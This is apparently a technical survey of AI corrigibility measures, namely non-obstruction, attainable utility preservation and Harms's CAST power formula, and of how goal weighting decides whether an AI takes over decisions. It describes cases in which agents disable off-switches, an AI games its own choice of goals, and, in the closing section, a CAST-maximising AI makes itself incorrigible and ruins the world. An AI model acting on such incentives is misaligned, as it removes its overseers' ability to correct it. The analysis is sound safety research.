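The difference can determine whether an AI takes over. Suppose the weights are those under which DECIDE won, with 0.60 on goal A, but goal A is now a mild preference that assigns 1 to outcome A and 0.9 to any other. Suppose too that a principal who fails to get A under LEAVE ALONE ends up with B. Then LEAVE ALONE scores 0.69, OPEN 0.94 and DECIDE 0.60, so the AI opens options. Rescaling the mild preference to run from 0 to 1 turns it back into the original goal A, and the AI decides for the principal even though the principal only slightly prefers A.

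Not stretching also has a drawback, because somebody must then judge how much dinner matters compared with everything else, which Alice's choices among dishes do not reveal. Heitzig and Potham settle this question in advance by using probabilities of success, so a trivial goal counts for as much as a vital one.

Multiplying a goal's payoffs by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain, so it affects non-obstruction only through the tolerance for small losses. If the tolerance is 0.1, an AI that lowers the principal's payoff by 0.05 on some goal passes, but it fails if the designer writes the same goal with payoffs ten times as large.

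### Leaving goals out

Few people would object to leaving out the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. But any irreversible act makes some goal impossible to achieve. Once a gardener has cut down a tree, for example, nobody can achieve the goal of having that tree standing next year. So to leave an AI free to do anything useful, a designer must also discard many other goals as not meaningful, and people will disagree about which ones.

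A wide goal space can include both a goal and its reverse without being self-contradictory, because the same AI behavior can help with either. For example, an AI that gave its principal a large sum of money and then shut itself off would help a principal who wanted to plant trees along a street as much as one who wanted to remove them.

Torture is a harder case. Suppose an AI helps its principal with most things and leaves them free to do the rest, but reliably prevents torture. This AI is obstructive if S includes the goal of torturing people, and passes if S leaves that goal out. Most people would want it to pass, and would probably still call an AI corrigible if it accepted correction from everyone except a person it knew intended to torture people. That judgment depends on the AI being right about the person, because a mistake would leave a blameless principal unable to correct it. Alignment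 researchers who have considered the exclusion see it as a protection against misuse that will be hard to achieve, and have tended to put it off until they know how to prevent accidents.

Exclusions that seem modest may matter most. Suppose a designer includes in S only the values that people hold today. An AI that learned those values exactly and then enforced them permanently, even on people who later changed their minds, would be non-obstructive with respect to S. It would fail only if S also contained values that people might adopt later. The game in Turner, in which the AI maximises over "a range of plausible objectives", also requires someone to decide which objectives are plausible.

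The four-outcome example shows how exclusions affect the two kinds of measure differently. The averages give equal weight to whichever goals remain.

| Goals left out | Courses that pass non-obstruction | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| none | LEAVE ALONE | OPEN (0.75) |
| A | LEAVE ALONE, OPEN | OPEN (1.00) |
| B | LEAVE ALONE, DECIDE | OPEN (0.67) |
| C and D | LEAVE ALONE | LEAVE ALONE (0.80) |

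Leaving goals out never makes non-obstruction harder to satisfy, because it only removes conditions, but it can raise or lower an average. A designer might reasonably leave out C and D because the principal could never have reached them alone. Non-obstruction then gives the same result as before, but the average now favours LEAVE ALONE because it no longer includes the gains that made OPEN attractive. The pairing behind the theorems about POWER also fails, because it works only if the relabelled goal is also in the goal space. OPEN ruins goal A, and C, the goal paired with A, is no longer in that space.

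Excluding torture from the possible goals does not make an AI prevent it. In an average over goals, the exclusion gives torture a weight of zero, so the AI would give up the principal's ability to torture for the slightest gain on the other goals, but it would not go out of its way to remove that ability. Under non-obstruction, the exclusion likewise permits the AI to block torture but does not require it to.

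### Modelling how the principal would act

Even once the goals are settled, the scores depend on the principal's policy function, which describes what the principal would do in pursuit of each goal. Suppose Alice orders her favourite dish 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. Her kitchen sends up what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 per cent of the time. On her ratings, her expected score is 44.5. It would be 70 if the kitchen never erred, and 50 if Alice never erred but the kitchen stayed the same.

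A designer who assumed that Alice always ordered what she wanted would therefore start from 50 and put the gain from an AI that fixed the kitchen at 30 points, when the true gain is 25.5. The designer would also give no credit to an AI that helped Alice order the dish she meant to, because under this assumption she never needs that help.

The principal's competence can also change which course of action the AI chooses. In the four-outcome example, the principal is assumed to get whichever of B, C and D they choose under OPEN. If having three options confuses the principal, so that they get the one they want only with probability q, the average for OPEN under equal weights is 0.75q, while LEAVE ALONE stays at 0.40. OPEN does better only if q is above about 0.53, so a principal who picked among the three at random would be better off if the AI did nothing.

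It is dangerous to model the principal as either less or more capable than they are. Underestimating them strengthens the case for DECIDE, as the earlier calculations showed, while overestimating them makes obstructive conduct look harmless. Suppose an AI buries the instructions for shutting it down on page 3,000 of a manual. If the designer models the principal as someone who reads everything and forgets nothing, the AI passes, because such a principal loses no control. In the extreme case, a principal far more capable than the AI could keep nearly all their options even if the AI were determined to turn the world into paperclips.

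The designer must also decide which actions the principal would be willing to take. Heitzig and Potham's objective can include models of social norms and limited human rationality. If a shop leaves its door unlocked, a hungry person who would never steal does not gain a way of getting food, but a model without norms would count the unlocked door as an increase in that person's power.

Observing a person's behaviour is not enough to determine this function, because we only see how people act on the goals they have, and the measure also depends on how they would act on goals they have never had. Researchers could narrow the gap by assigning volunteers goals and paying them for success, though people may pursue an assigned goal quite differently from one they care about. Proponents of non-obstruction accept that no one can work out the function in full, and they offer the condition as a way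 of thinking about AI systems rather than as something to build into one.

Computing a score requires a model of the principal, which either the designer or the AI can supply. A designer can write the model down before deployment, and an outside evaluator can then check it. A model that the AI learns for itself may become more accurate, but the AI's own opinion of the principal's competence then helps determine whether it leaves the principal in charge. In the four-outcome example, an AI that put the principal's success rate at 0.7 would never choose LEAVE ALONE, whatever the weight on goal A, if the remaining weight were split equally among the other goals. A designer who lets the AI learn the model could limit this risk by setting a minimum level of competence that the AI must assume, but would have to choose and defend that minimum.

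## Giving every goal equal weight

After a designer chooses which goals to include, the simplest way to weight them is equally, so each of N goals gets a weight of 1/N.

The usual argument for giving every goal equal weight is that it favours nobody. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats equal weights as expressing a designer's or observer's ignorance of which goal a person holds. It also points out that a measure can weight goals equally without explicit weights. Heitzig and Potham's power formula does so by summing over goals, since a sum over N goals is N times the average over them. An AI that uses this formula behaves as if every goal were equally likely.

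Another argument for equal weights comes from information theory. The entropy of a distribution, the sum of −p log₂ p over its weights, measures its uncertainty. Four equally weighted goals have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. A weight of 0.60 on one goal, with the rest shared equally, gives about 1.6 bits. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a designer picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know, because any other choice would assume information they don't have. A designer who knows only the list of goals therefore gives them equal weights. A designer who has a reason to put weight p on goal A splits the remainder equally among the other goals, as in the four-outcome example so far.

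Equal weights also give an AI little reason to take over. Suppose there are n outcomes and each goal assigns a value of 1 to exactly one of them and 0 to the rest. An AI that brings about an outcome itself satisfies one goal in n, so it scores 1/n. If it leaves the principal a choice among m outcomes, and the principal gets the right one, when it is available, with probability q, the AI scores qm/n. Taking over scores higher only if qm is less than 1. A principal who picked blindly would have q = 1/m, which makes qm exactly 1, so the AI never gains by deciding for a principal who does better than chance.

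### What the AI does under equal weights

An AI can avoid taking over without being careful. Under equal weights, the AI in the four-outcome example prefers OPEN to LEAVE ALONE by 0.75 to 0.40, and so permanently destroys A.

Suppose the outcomes are four uses for a piece of land: keeping an old wood (A), a car park (B), a school (C) and a clinic (D). At present the town can try to keep the wood or fell it for a car park, and either way it succeeds 8 times in 10. Under OPEN, the AI fells the wood and prepares the ground so that the town can have any of the other three with certainty. The town's chance of success falls by 0.8 if it wants the wood, rises by 0.2 if it wants the car park, and rises by 1 if it wants the school or the clinic. The net gain is 1.4 across the four goals, or 0.35 per goal, which raises the average chance of success from 0.40 to 0.75.

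The AI would cut down the wood even if the town had spent a century looking after it, because nothing the town says or does changes the weights. Fixed weights are useful where an AI might misread people or manipulate what they say, but here they lead the AI to ignore good evidence and do something irreversible.

### How the division of outcomes changes the choice

The designer listed the wood as one outcome, but could have distinguished a wood with a footpath, a wood with a fence and a wood left wild. Divide A into k variants, all of which the town can choose under LEAVE ALONE and none of which survives OPEN. There are now k + 3 goals with equal weights. The town can reach k + 1 of the outcomes under LEAVE ALONE, each with a probability of 0.8, and three under OPEN with certainty. The scores are

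- LEAVE ALONE: 0.8(k + 1)/(k + 3)
- OPEN: 3/(k + 3)
- DECIDE: 1/(k + 3), since the AI can bring about only one variant

| Variants of A | LEAVE ALONE | OPEN | DECIDE | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | OPEN |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.20 | OPEN |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.17 | LEAVE ALONE |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 | LEAVE ALONE |

With three variants the AI spares the wood, although the land, the town and the AI's abilities are the same as before. Dividing an outcome into variants raises the combined weight of the goals that depend on it. With k variants, the goals that need the wood have a combined weight of k/(k + 3), which is 0.40 for two variants and 0.50 for three. The AI switches from OPEN to LEAVE ALONE at a weight of 11/23 (about 0.478), as it did when the designer set the weight directly.

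A designer more interested in parking than in trees might instead divide B into several kinds of car park. This never helps LEAVE ALONE, however many kinds there are, because the town can reach each of them more reliably under OPEN. If the attainable utilities are squared, as in Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, the measure switches to LEAVE ALONE at four variants of A instead of three.

An AI that learns its own model of the world may also decide how finely to divide outcomes, and so influence its own score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion study of how an AI can game the choice of goals in this type of objective.

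Leaving goals out does not solve the problem. Empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence later states, contains no goals. But in a world without chance events, it equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable courses of events the person can bring about, so it divides outcomes as finely as the model allows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer an interface that gives a person broad influence over things irrelevant to every candidate goal, even when another interface would let the person attain every goal. They also simulated random one-step worlds and compared three scores: empowerment, the power formula, and how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching. The scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

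### The principle of indifference

Philosophers of probability have argued about this problem for more than a century. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities should get equal probabilities when no evidence favours one over another. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside that circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the two ends of the chord at random on the circumference. It is 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The answers differ because each method gives equal weight to a different set of possibilities.

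The same difficulty can arise without anybody dividing an outcome. Suppose a principal wants a train to cover 100 kilometres at some speed between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, so the journey takes between one and two hours. Equal weights over speeds put half the weight on speeds above 75 kilometres an hour. At 75, the journey takes 80 minutes, so equal weights over journey times put only a third of the weight on those same speeds. An AI considering a change that would limit the train to 75 would therefore count a loss on half of the principal's possible goals if the designer weighted speeds equally, but on a third of them if the designer weighted journey times equally.

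The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the best-known reply. Bertrand's question specifies neither the size of the circle nor its position, so the answer should stay the same if someone enlarges or shifts it. Only the method that gives 1/2 meets this requirement. Critics answer that Jaynes solved a more specific problem than the one Bertrand posed. A designer can likewise ask which changes of description leave the problem the same. If the designer knows nothing that distinguishes the school from the clinic, swapping their names leaves the problem the same, which supports giving them equal weights. Dividing the wood into three changes the list of goals itself, so symmetry can justify equal weights on a given list without showing which list to use.

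Another reply is to divide outcomes only where the difference matters to the principal. This is sensible, and probably what most designers would do without thinking about it, but it requires some knowledge of what the principal values, which equal weights were supposed to make unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham hope to avoid needing data about any one individual by taking the possible goals from the general picture of human goals that large language models acquire in training. The weights would then depend on how finely people distinguish one thing from another in their writing.

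A designer can also assign weights in stages. If the four land uses get 1/4 each, and the variants of the wood share the wood's quarter, LEAVE ALONE stays at 0.40 and OPEN at 0.75 however many variants there are. But the result still depends on how the designer divides the goals in the first stage. If the designer first divides them into "wood" and "no wood", with a half for each, then B, C and D get a sixth each, and LEAVE ALONE scores higher than OPEN, at 0.53 to 0.50.

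In practice, the most useful reply seems to be trying several reasonable divisions and seeing which results hold under all of them. Here OPEN wins under some and LEAVE ALONE under others, but DECIDE wins under none. With equal weights, then, it is clear that the AI should not take the decision away from the town, but not whether it should fell the wood.

### Endless lists of goals

Equal weights are impossible when the list of possible goals is endless, as it is if a designer includes every goal that anyone could write down. The weights must add up to one, but if each goal gets the same weight above zero, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero.

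If a designer gives equal weight to the first N goals on the list and sees where the results settle as N grows, the results depend on the order of the list. Suppose goals that need the wood alternate with goals that don't. The combined weight of the wood goals then settles at 1/2. If the list is rearranged so that two wood goals come before each of the others, it still contains every goal exactly once, but the combined weight of the wood goals settles at 2/3.

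The same problem arises if a goal can assign any number to an outcome, because no probability distribution is uniform over all numbers. POWER under uniform rewards avoids this problem by using finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1. If the list of possible goals is infinite, weights that sum to one must eventually become arbitrarily small, so a designer has to favour some goals over others.

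### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers have tested randomly chosen, equally weighted goals in practice, though the main experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used small learning agents. The method is attainable utility preservation, the penalty that Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency*. The agent has a task with a reward R, and the designer adds a set of auxiliary goals, meaning goals that the agent never has to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best on that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. In place of R, the agent maximises

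R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, on which the agent could score 10 each if it did nothing now. An action that earns 1 on the task would change these to 6 and 12. The changes add up to 6, and dividing by 20 gives 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the action is worth about 0.8 instead of 1.

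The penalty protects the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, as a proxy for the principal's ability to achieve theirs. Heitzig and Potham object to this, as does *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026). The proxy works when the agent and the principal depend on the same things, as when a crate stuck in a corner is stuck for both. It fails when the agent can do something that the principal cannot. For example, if an AI locks a room and keeps the code, the principal can no longer get in, but the AI has lost none of its own abilities.

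In the four-outcome example, the penalty works differently from an average over the principal's goals. Suppose the AI could bring about any of the four outcomes itself. OPEN puts one of the four out of its reach, a penalty of 1/4 before multiplying by λ, and DECIDE puts three out of its reach, a penalty of 3/4. LEAVE ALONE has no penalty, so the AI leaves the wood standing unless it gets a task reward for felling it. With such a reward, the AI's choice can still depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the reward is 0.3 and λ is 1, the AI fells the wood when the wood counts as one outcome, but not when it counts as three, because the penalty for OPEN is then 3/6.

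Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids. In each, the agent could move in four directions or stay still, for up to 20 steps. It earned 1 for the task, and a score it did not observe subtracted 2 for a specified side effect. By default there were 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. One grid has the crate that the agent can push irreversibly into a corner, and another has the off-switch. In the other three, the agent should avoid bumping into a pacing human, should not stop a pallet on its way to a human, and should not put a vase back on a conveyor belt after earning a reward for saving it.

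The agents in the table below planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, except the one without a model and the one without a penalty.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full method | none |
| No model, comparing one step ahead | off-switch |
| Penalty for losses only | off-switch |
| Comparison with the starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| Comparison with never having acted | vase |
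| Relative reachability, an earlier method | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | crate, human, off-switch |

The failures reflect the baseline and the type of change penalised more than the goals. Relative reachability, for example, uses different goals, one for reaching each state, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The tests therefore give little reason to prefer one goal distribution to another. Only one of them tests corrigibility, by shutting the agent down unless it disables a switch within two steps.

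### A single generated goal in a larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. These worlds have billions of states, so an agent could not feasibly learn to pursue a goal that gives each state its own random number. The team instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that goal, then 3.9 million learning the real task under the penalty.

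The agent had four tasks, such as building patterns of grey cells in marked places. It could damage green patterns along the way, and the task reward ignored them. The measure of side effects was how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task alone.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
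|---|---|---|
| Build, still world, few green cells | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build, still world, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

This result is better than one would expect from a goal nobody designed. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers what an agent can achieve on a wide range of goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. The method did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, which surprised them. They also tested a variant that replaced the learned number with a random combination of the values in the image. This variant cut side effects by 48 per cent in the world with random new cells, but did no better than PPO in the red-cell task.

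When the agents were also tested in the worlds they had trained in, side effects tended to rise with the number of training worlds but stayed below PPO's. The SafeLife results show that in some worlds the choice of goal matters less than one might fear, but they are not evidence for equal weights, because there was only one auxiliary goal and it had all the weight.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

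*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) treats side effects as a problem because someone may want a different task done later in the same place. Its agent earns an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and every state has the same weight. An agent that needs N steps to reach a state scores γ^N for it, where γ is the discount rate. The extra reward is proportional to the average score over all states.

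This averages over goals with equal weights, and like OPEN it can lead to meddling. In one grid, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a human who will eat it. An agent with the extra reward takes the dish off the belt, because no future task can involve the sushi once the human has eaten it.

Unequal weights would hardly help. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world that by default changes irreversibly from one state to a second. The agent has an incentive to prevent this change whenever the weight on the first state exceeds 1 − γ times the weight on the second. If γ is 0.99, the designer can remove the incentive only by giving the second state at least a hundred times the weight of the first.

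They changed the combining rule instead. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that a reference agent, which did nothing during the present task, could also have carried it out. When the environment has no randomness, each goal counts for the lower of the agent's score and the reference agent's score. The next table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. Its second row compares this rule with a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

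| Extra reward | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Wedges box | Side effects in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relying on reversibility fails when the task requires an irreversible step, because the agent then has no reason to avoid other irreversible effects. An approximate version that uses a neural network, meant for larger worlds, was less reliable. It still took the sushi 0.05 times per episode with the reference agent, compared with 0.64 times without it. In a three-box puzzle, it caused about one side effect per episode, while the ordinary agent caused three.

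The same cap changes the result when it is applied to the principal's abilities in the four-outcome example. OPEN gets credit only for goal B, at 0.8, because the town could not have had the school or the clinic without the AI. Under equal weights, LEAVE ALONE scores 0.40 and the other two score 0.20 each. LEAVE ALONE would be at least as good as the others under any weights and any division of the wood, since no course can beat the baseline on any goal. But the AI then has no incentive to help the town get a school.

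The cap makes the baseline more important, and the two groups disagree about which baseline to use. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues object with the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, but after that the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Comparing with never having acted gives the agent a reason to close it, but in Turner's conveyor-belt test that comparison led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

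### When random goals stop working

Random goals worked in small worlds, where nearly every goal needs the same few things, but they work less well in larger worlds. Under uniform random rewards, having n lasting outcomes to choose from is worth n/(n + 1) on average, as in the calculation of POWER. An accident that cuts four outcomes to two lowers this value from 0.80 to 0.67, while one that cuts a thousand to five hundred lowers it by only 0.001. Both accidents remove half the outcomes, but the penalty is more than a hundred times smaller in the larger world.

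Another problem is that an AI able to rebuild anything it broke would lose almost none of its own attainable utility by breaking things, even if its principal could never repair them. Turner and colleagues also note that some environments have no action equivalent to doing nothing, and that an agent may have distant effects that its own abilities do not reflect. Turner says in his thesis that he does not offer a reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

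More recent work has mostly kept the penalty and replaced the random goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested a similar penalty on language-model agents and reduced harmful behaviour, but the penalty measured changes in scores from overseers that the designer had chosen for the purpose, so the result is weak evidence about random goals. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine different situations and penalises actions that make them worse. An agent that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test in 2019, so this design would need some other way to stop an AI from avoiding shutdown. The proofs in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) require only that the auxiliary goals be diverse. Krakovna and colleagues left the distribution of future tasks open and suggested that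 designers might learn it from human feedback.

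## Giving simpler goals more weight

If the list of possible goals never ends, a designer has to give nearly all of them very small weights and needs a rule for doing so. Under simplicity weighting, the rule is that the longer a goal's description, the smaller its weight. The designer picks a language in which strings of 0s and 1s describe goals, and finds the shortest description of each. The length of that string in bits is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(v) for a goal v. Every extra bit halves the weight:

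Q(v) = 2^(−K(v)), divided by the sum of these numbers over all goals.

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights makes them add up to 1. If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the sum before dividing is at most 1, however many goals there are.

In the four-outcome example, suppose one language describes goals A, B, C and D as 0, 10, 110 and 111. These descriptions are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Another language describes the same goals as 110, 111, 10 and 0, which gives D the largest weight. The average scores are as follows.

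| Lengths for A, B, C, D | LEAVE ALONE | OPEN | DECIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3 bits | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1 bits | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

If A is the old wood, the AI leaves it standing under the first language and cuts it down under the second, even though the goals are the same in both and neither language contains an error.

Besides coping with endless lists, simplicity weighting makes it harder for a designer to raise the importance of the wood by dividing it into variants, which equal weights allow. Suppose a language describes the variants by adding bits to the description of the wood, such as 00 for a wood with a footpath and 01 for one without. The two variants then share the wood's weight of 1/2, and LEAVE ALONE still scores 0.60. Similarly, a room with ninety-nine trivial choices would gain little, because it takes six or seven more bits to specify one of them.

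### A measure of power with fixed weights

In *1. The CAST Strategy* and its companion essays, Harms (2024) argued for building an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, a proposal he later developed with Potham. *0. CAST*, the introduction to the series, lists among its aims a new formalism, which gives simpler goals more weight when measuring a principal's power.

It treats the principal's goal as a cause of the principal's action, and the action as a cause of the outcome. The AI may also pick up signs of the goal in other ways, for instance from the principal's face. Let x be the situation, including what the AI does, and let v be the principal's goal. Draw a second goal v′ from the distribution Q. Then

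localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

In the first term, the principal acts as someone with goal v would, but every other sign the AI could read points to v′, and the outcome is d. In the second term, both the action and the other signs come from v′, and the outcome is d′. Both terms measure the outcome by v, so their difference is how much better things turn out by that standard when the principal acts on v than when they act on v′, a goal drawn at random.

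The first term deliberately gives the AI mismatched signs to test whether the outcome follows the principal's action. Harms's earlier definition compared the principal's action with doing nothing. Under it, an AI could watch for any movement, read the principal's wishes from their body language, and rearrange the world accordingly. The principal would score as powerful even though their choice of action made no difference.

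His example is Queen Alice's dinner, used earlier to illustrate the policy function. With servants who get her order right 70 per cent of the time and ignore everything else, her expected score was 44.5, which is the first term. For the second term, suppose Q gives each dish a random whole number between −100 and 100. Each dish is then equally likely to be the favourite, and so equally likely to arrive. The second term is therefore the average of Alice's ratings for pizza, cake and broccoli, (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, about 31.

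If the servants always bring what Alice orders, the first term rises to 70 and the second stays the same, so her local power is about 56. Now suppose they ignore what she says, read her mind and always bring her favourite dish. In both terms, the mind they read is that of someone with goal v′, so they serve that person's favourite. The terms are therefore equal and her local power is 0, even though the real Alice gets pizza every night.

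Zero seems the right score for a measure of corrigibility to give here, even though the queen's every wish comes true. If she told these servants to stop cooking and they judged that she would rather eat, they would keep cooking. The formula also gives 0 if the AI finds pizza easiest to supply and pressures everyone into ordering it, because what people order then no longer depends on their goals.

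The remaining definitions build on this one:

- power(x) is the average of localPower(x, v) over goals v drawn from Q.
- empowerment(π), for an AI that follows policy π, is the power one expects under π minus the power one expects if the AI does nothing.
- corrigibility(π) is empowerment(π) multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the AI's conduct shifts the principal's actual values.

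Q therefore supplies both the goals used to score the outcomes and the random goals used for comparison. Harms fixes Q in advance because weights that followed the principal's real values would give the AI a reason to alter those values. He chose simplicity weights because the list of possible goals is usually infinite, and he called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

The subtraction in the formula prevents DECIDE from scoring well just because the designer gives goal A a large weight. In the four-outcome example with equal weights, each outcome satisfies exactly one goal in four, so the second term is always 0.25. LEAVE ALONE scores 0.15, OPEN 0.50 and DECIDE 0. DECIDE would score 0 under any other weights too, even with 99 per cent of the weight on goal A, because outcome A arrives whatever the principal does and the two terms cancel. Without the subtraction, DECIDE would score highest once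 the weight on goal A was large enough.

### Why the invariance theorem does not settle the choice of language

Defenders of simplicity weighting can appeal to the invariance theorem. An interpreter for one general-purpose programming language can be written in any other, and attaching it to a description in the first language produces a description in the second. The shortest descriptions of a goal in the two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every goal.

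Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction weights programs by their simplicity. The complexity of a computable sequence limits how many mistakes his method makes on it. The theorem implies that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which hardly matters over a long enough sequence.

But a fixed difference in length means a fixed factor in weight, and the factor can be enormous. An interpreter 100 characters long takes 800 bits, so the theorem allows the relative weight of two goals to change by a factor of at least 2^800, a number with 241 digits. In the four-outcome example, three bits are enough to change the AI's conduct completely. Suppose the descriptions of B, C and D are all equally long, and each is a few bits longer than that of A. A plain average gives these scores:

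| Extra bits for B, C and D | Weight on A | LEAVE ALONE | OPEN | DECIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

At two extra bits, LEAVE ALONE and DECIDE tie. At three, the AI takes the decision away from the principal. For comparison, a single typed character usually takes eight bits.

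The other difference is that a predictor keeps receiving evidence. If its starting language is bad, it makes some early mistakes, and then the data outweigh the starting weights. The designer fixes Q so that nothing the AI sees or does can change it, so any bias the language introduces is permanent.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of language can affect an agent that acts as well as predicts. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The paper proves that for any computable way of behaving, there is a language for describing environments that makes AIXI stick to it. With that language, AIXI gives a large weight to an environment that works normally while the agent follows the prescribed behaviour but gives no further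 reward once it deviates. AIXI then deviates only if it already expects almost no reward, so it never finds out that deviating would not have ended its rewards. If the prescribed behaviour is to predict a sequence of bits and get one in three right, AIXI will do that, although random guessing would get about half right.

Their result about scoring is closer to the present problem. Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, which has much the same form as an average of attainable utility over all describable goals. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a language under which its score is as close as one likes to the highest possible.

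These theorems concern weights on environments, whereas Q puts weights on goals, so they don't transfer directly. But a similar construction works for goals. If we describe any one goal as 0 and put ten 1s in front of every other goal's description, the chosen goal weighs 1/2 and all the others together weigh at most 1/1024, before the weights are scaled to sum to one. The chosen goal's share is then at least 99.8 per cent, although the other descriptions are only ten bits longer. If the chosen goal is A, an AI that maximises the plain average takes over.

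No sensible designer would pick such a language on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One could require that the language and some trusted reference language each have a short interpreter in the other, but Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the reference language. They also describe Markus Müller's search for a natural weighting of languages based on how easily each can simulate the others. He found that no such distribution exists.

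*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration method can ease the problem. An agent that sometimes tries actions that look bad under its starting weights can discover that those weights were wrong. Nothing comparable can correct Q, because no experiment would reveal how much weight a goal ought to have in a measure that ignores what the principal actually wants.

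Languages that nobody designed to favor a particular goal can also give the same goals different weights. Suppose one language describes goals in terms of physical quantities such as position, density and temperature. A flat, uniform surface is easy to specify in it, so the car park gets a fairly large weight. A clinic gets very little, because what makes a building a clinic is what doctors and patients do there. In a language built on an English dictionary, both take a word or two. Either language is defensible, and the choice between them matters far more than a difference of three bits.

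A designer who uses simplicity weights could at least calculate the result under several reasonable languages and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. Like trying several ways of dividing outcomes under equal weights, this would probably rule out some bad courses of action but leave little agreement on the rest.

### The flaw in the subtracted term

*Serious Flaws in CAST* (Harms, November 2025) reports that an AI maximising Harms's measure of power would have reason to ruin the world. Harms missed the problem in 2024, and apparently so did every researcher who read the essays.

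To see how it arises, suppose that the principal's order reveals their goal exactly, that the AI can also read the principal's goal directly, and that it can bring about any outcome. Write f(s, o) for the outcome the AI brings about when it reads goal s in the principal and the order expresses goal o. The measure becomes

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))],

with v and v′ drawn separately from Q. In the first term, the goal that the AI reads usually differs from the goal behind the order. In the second, the two always match. Harms had reasoned that the AI could not do much damage in the second term, because it sees only v′ and cannot know which v will score the result. He expected it to settle for following orders in both cases.

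But the AI can check whether the order fits the goal it reads. If the order doesn't fit, the AI obeys, which raises the first term. If it does fit, the AI makes the outcome as bad as possible for as many goals as it can, counting each by its weight in Q, which lowers the subtracted term. The check doesn't lower the AI's score, because whenever v and v′ happen to be the same, the two terms contain the same outcome and cancel.

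A real principal usually orders what they want, so the AI would find that the order matches the goal and would make the outcome as bad as it could. *Serious Flaws in CAST* suggests that the easiest way to do this would be for the AI to make itself incorrigible and then turn as much of the universe as possible into something that typical goals rate as terrible.

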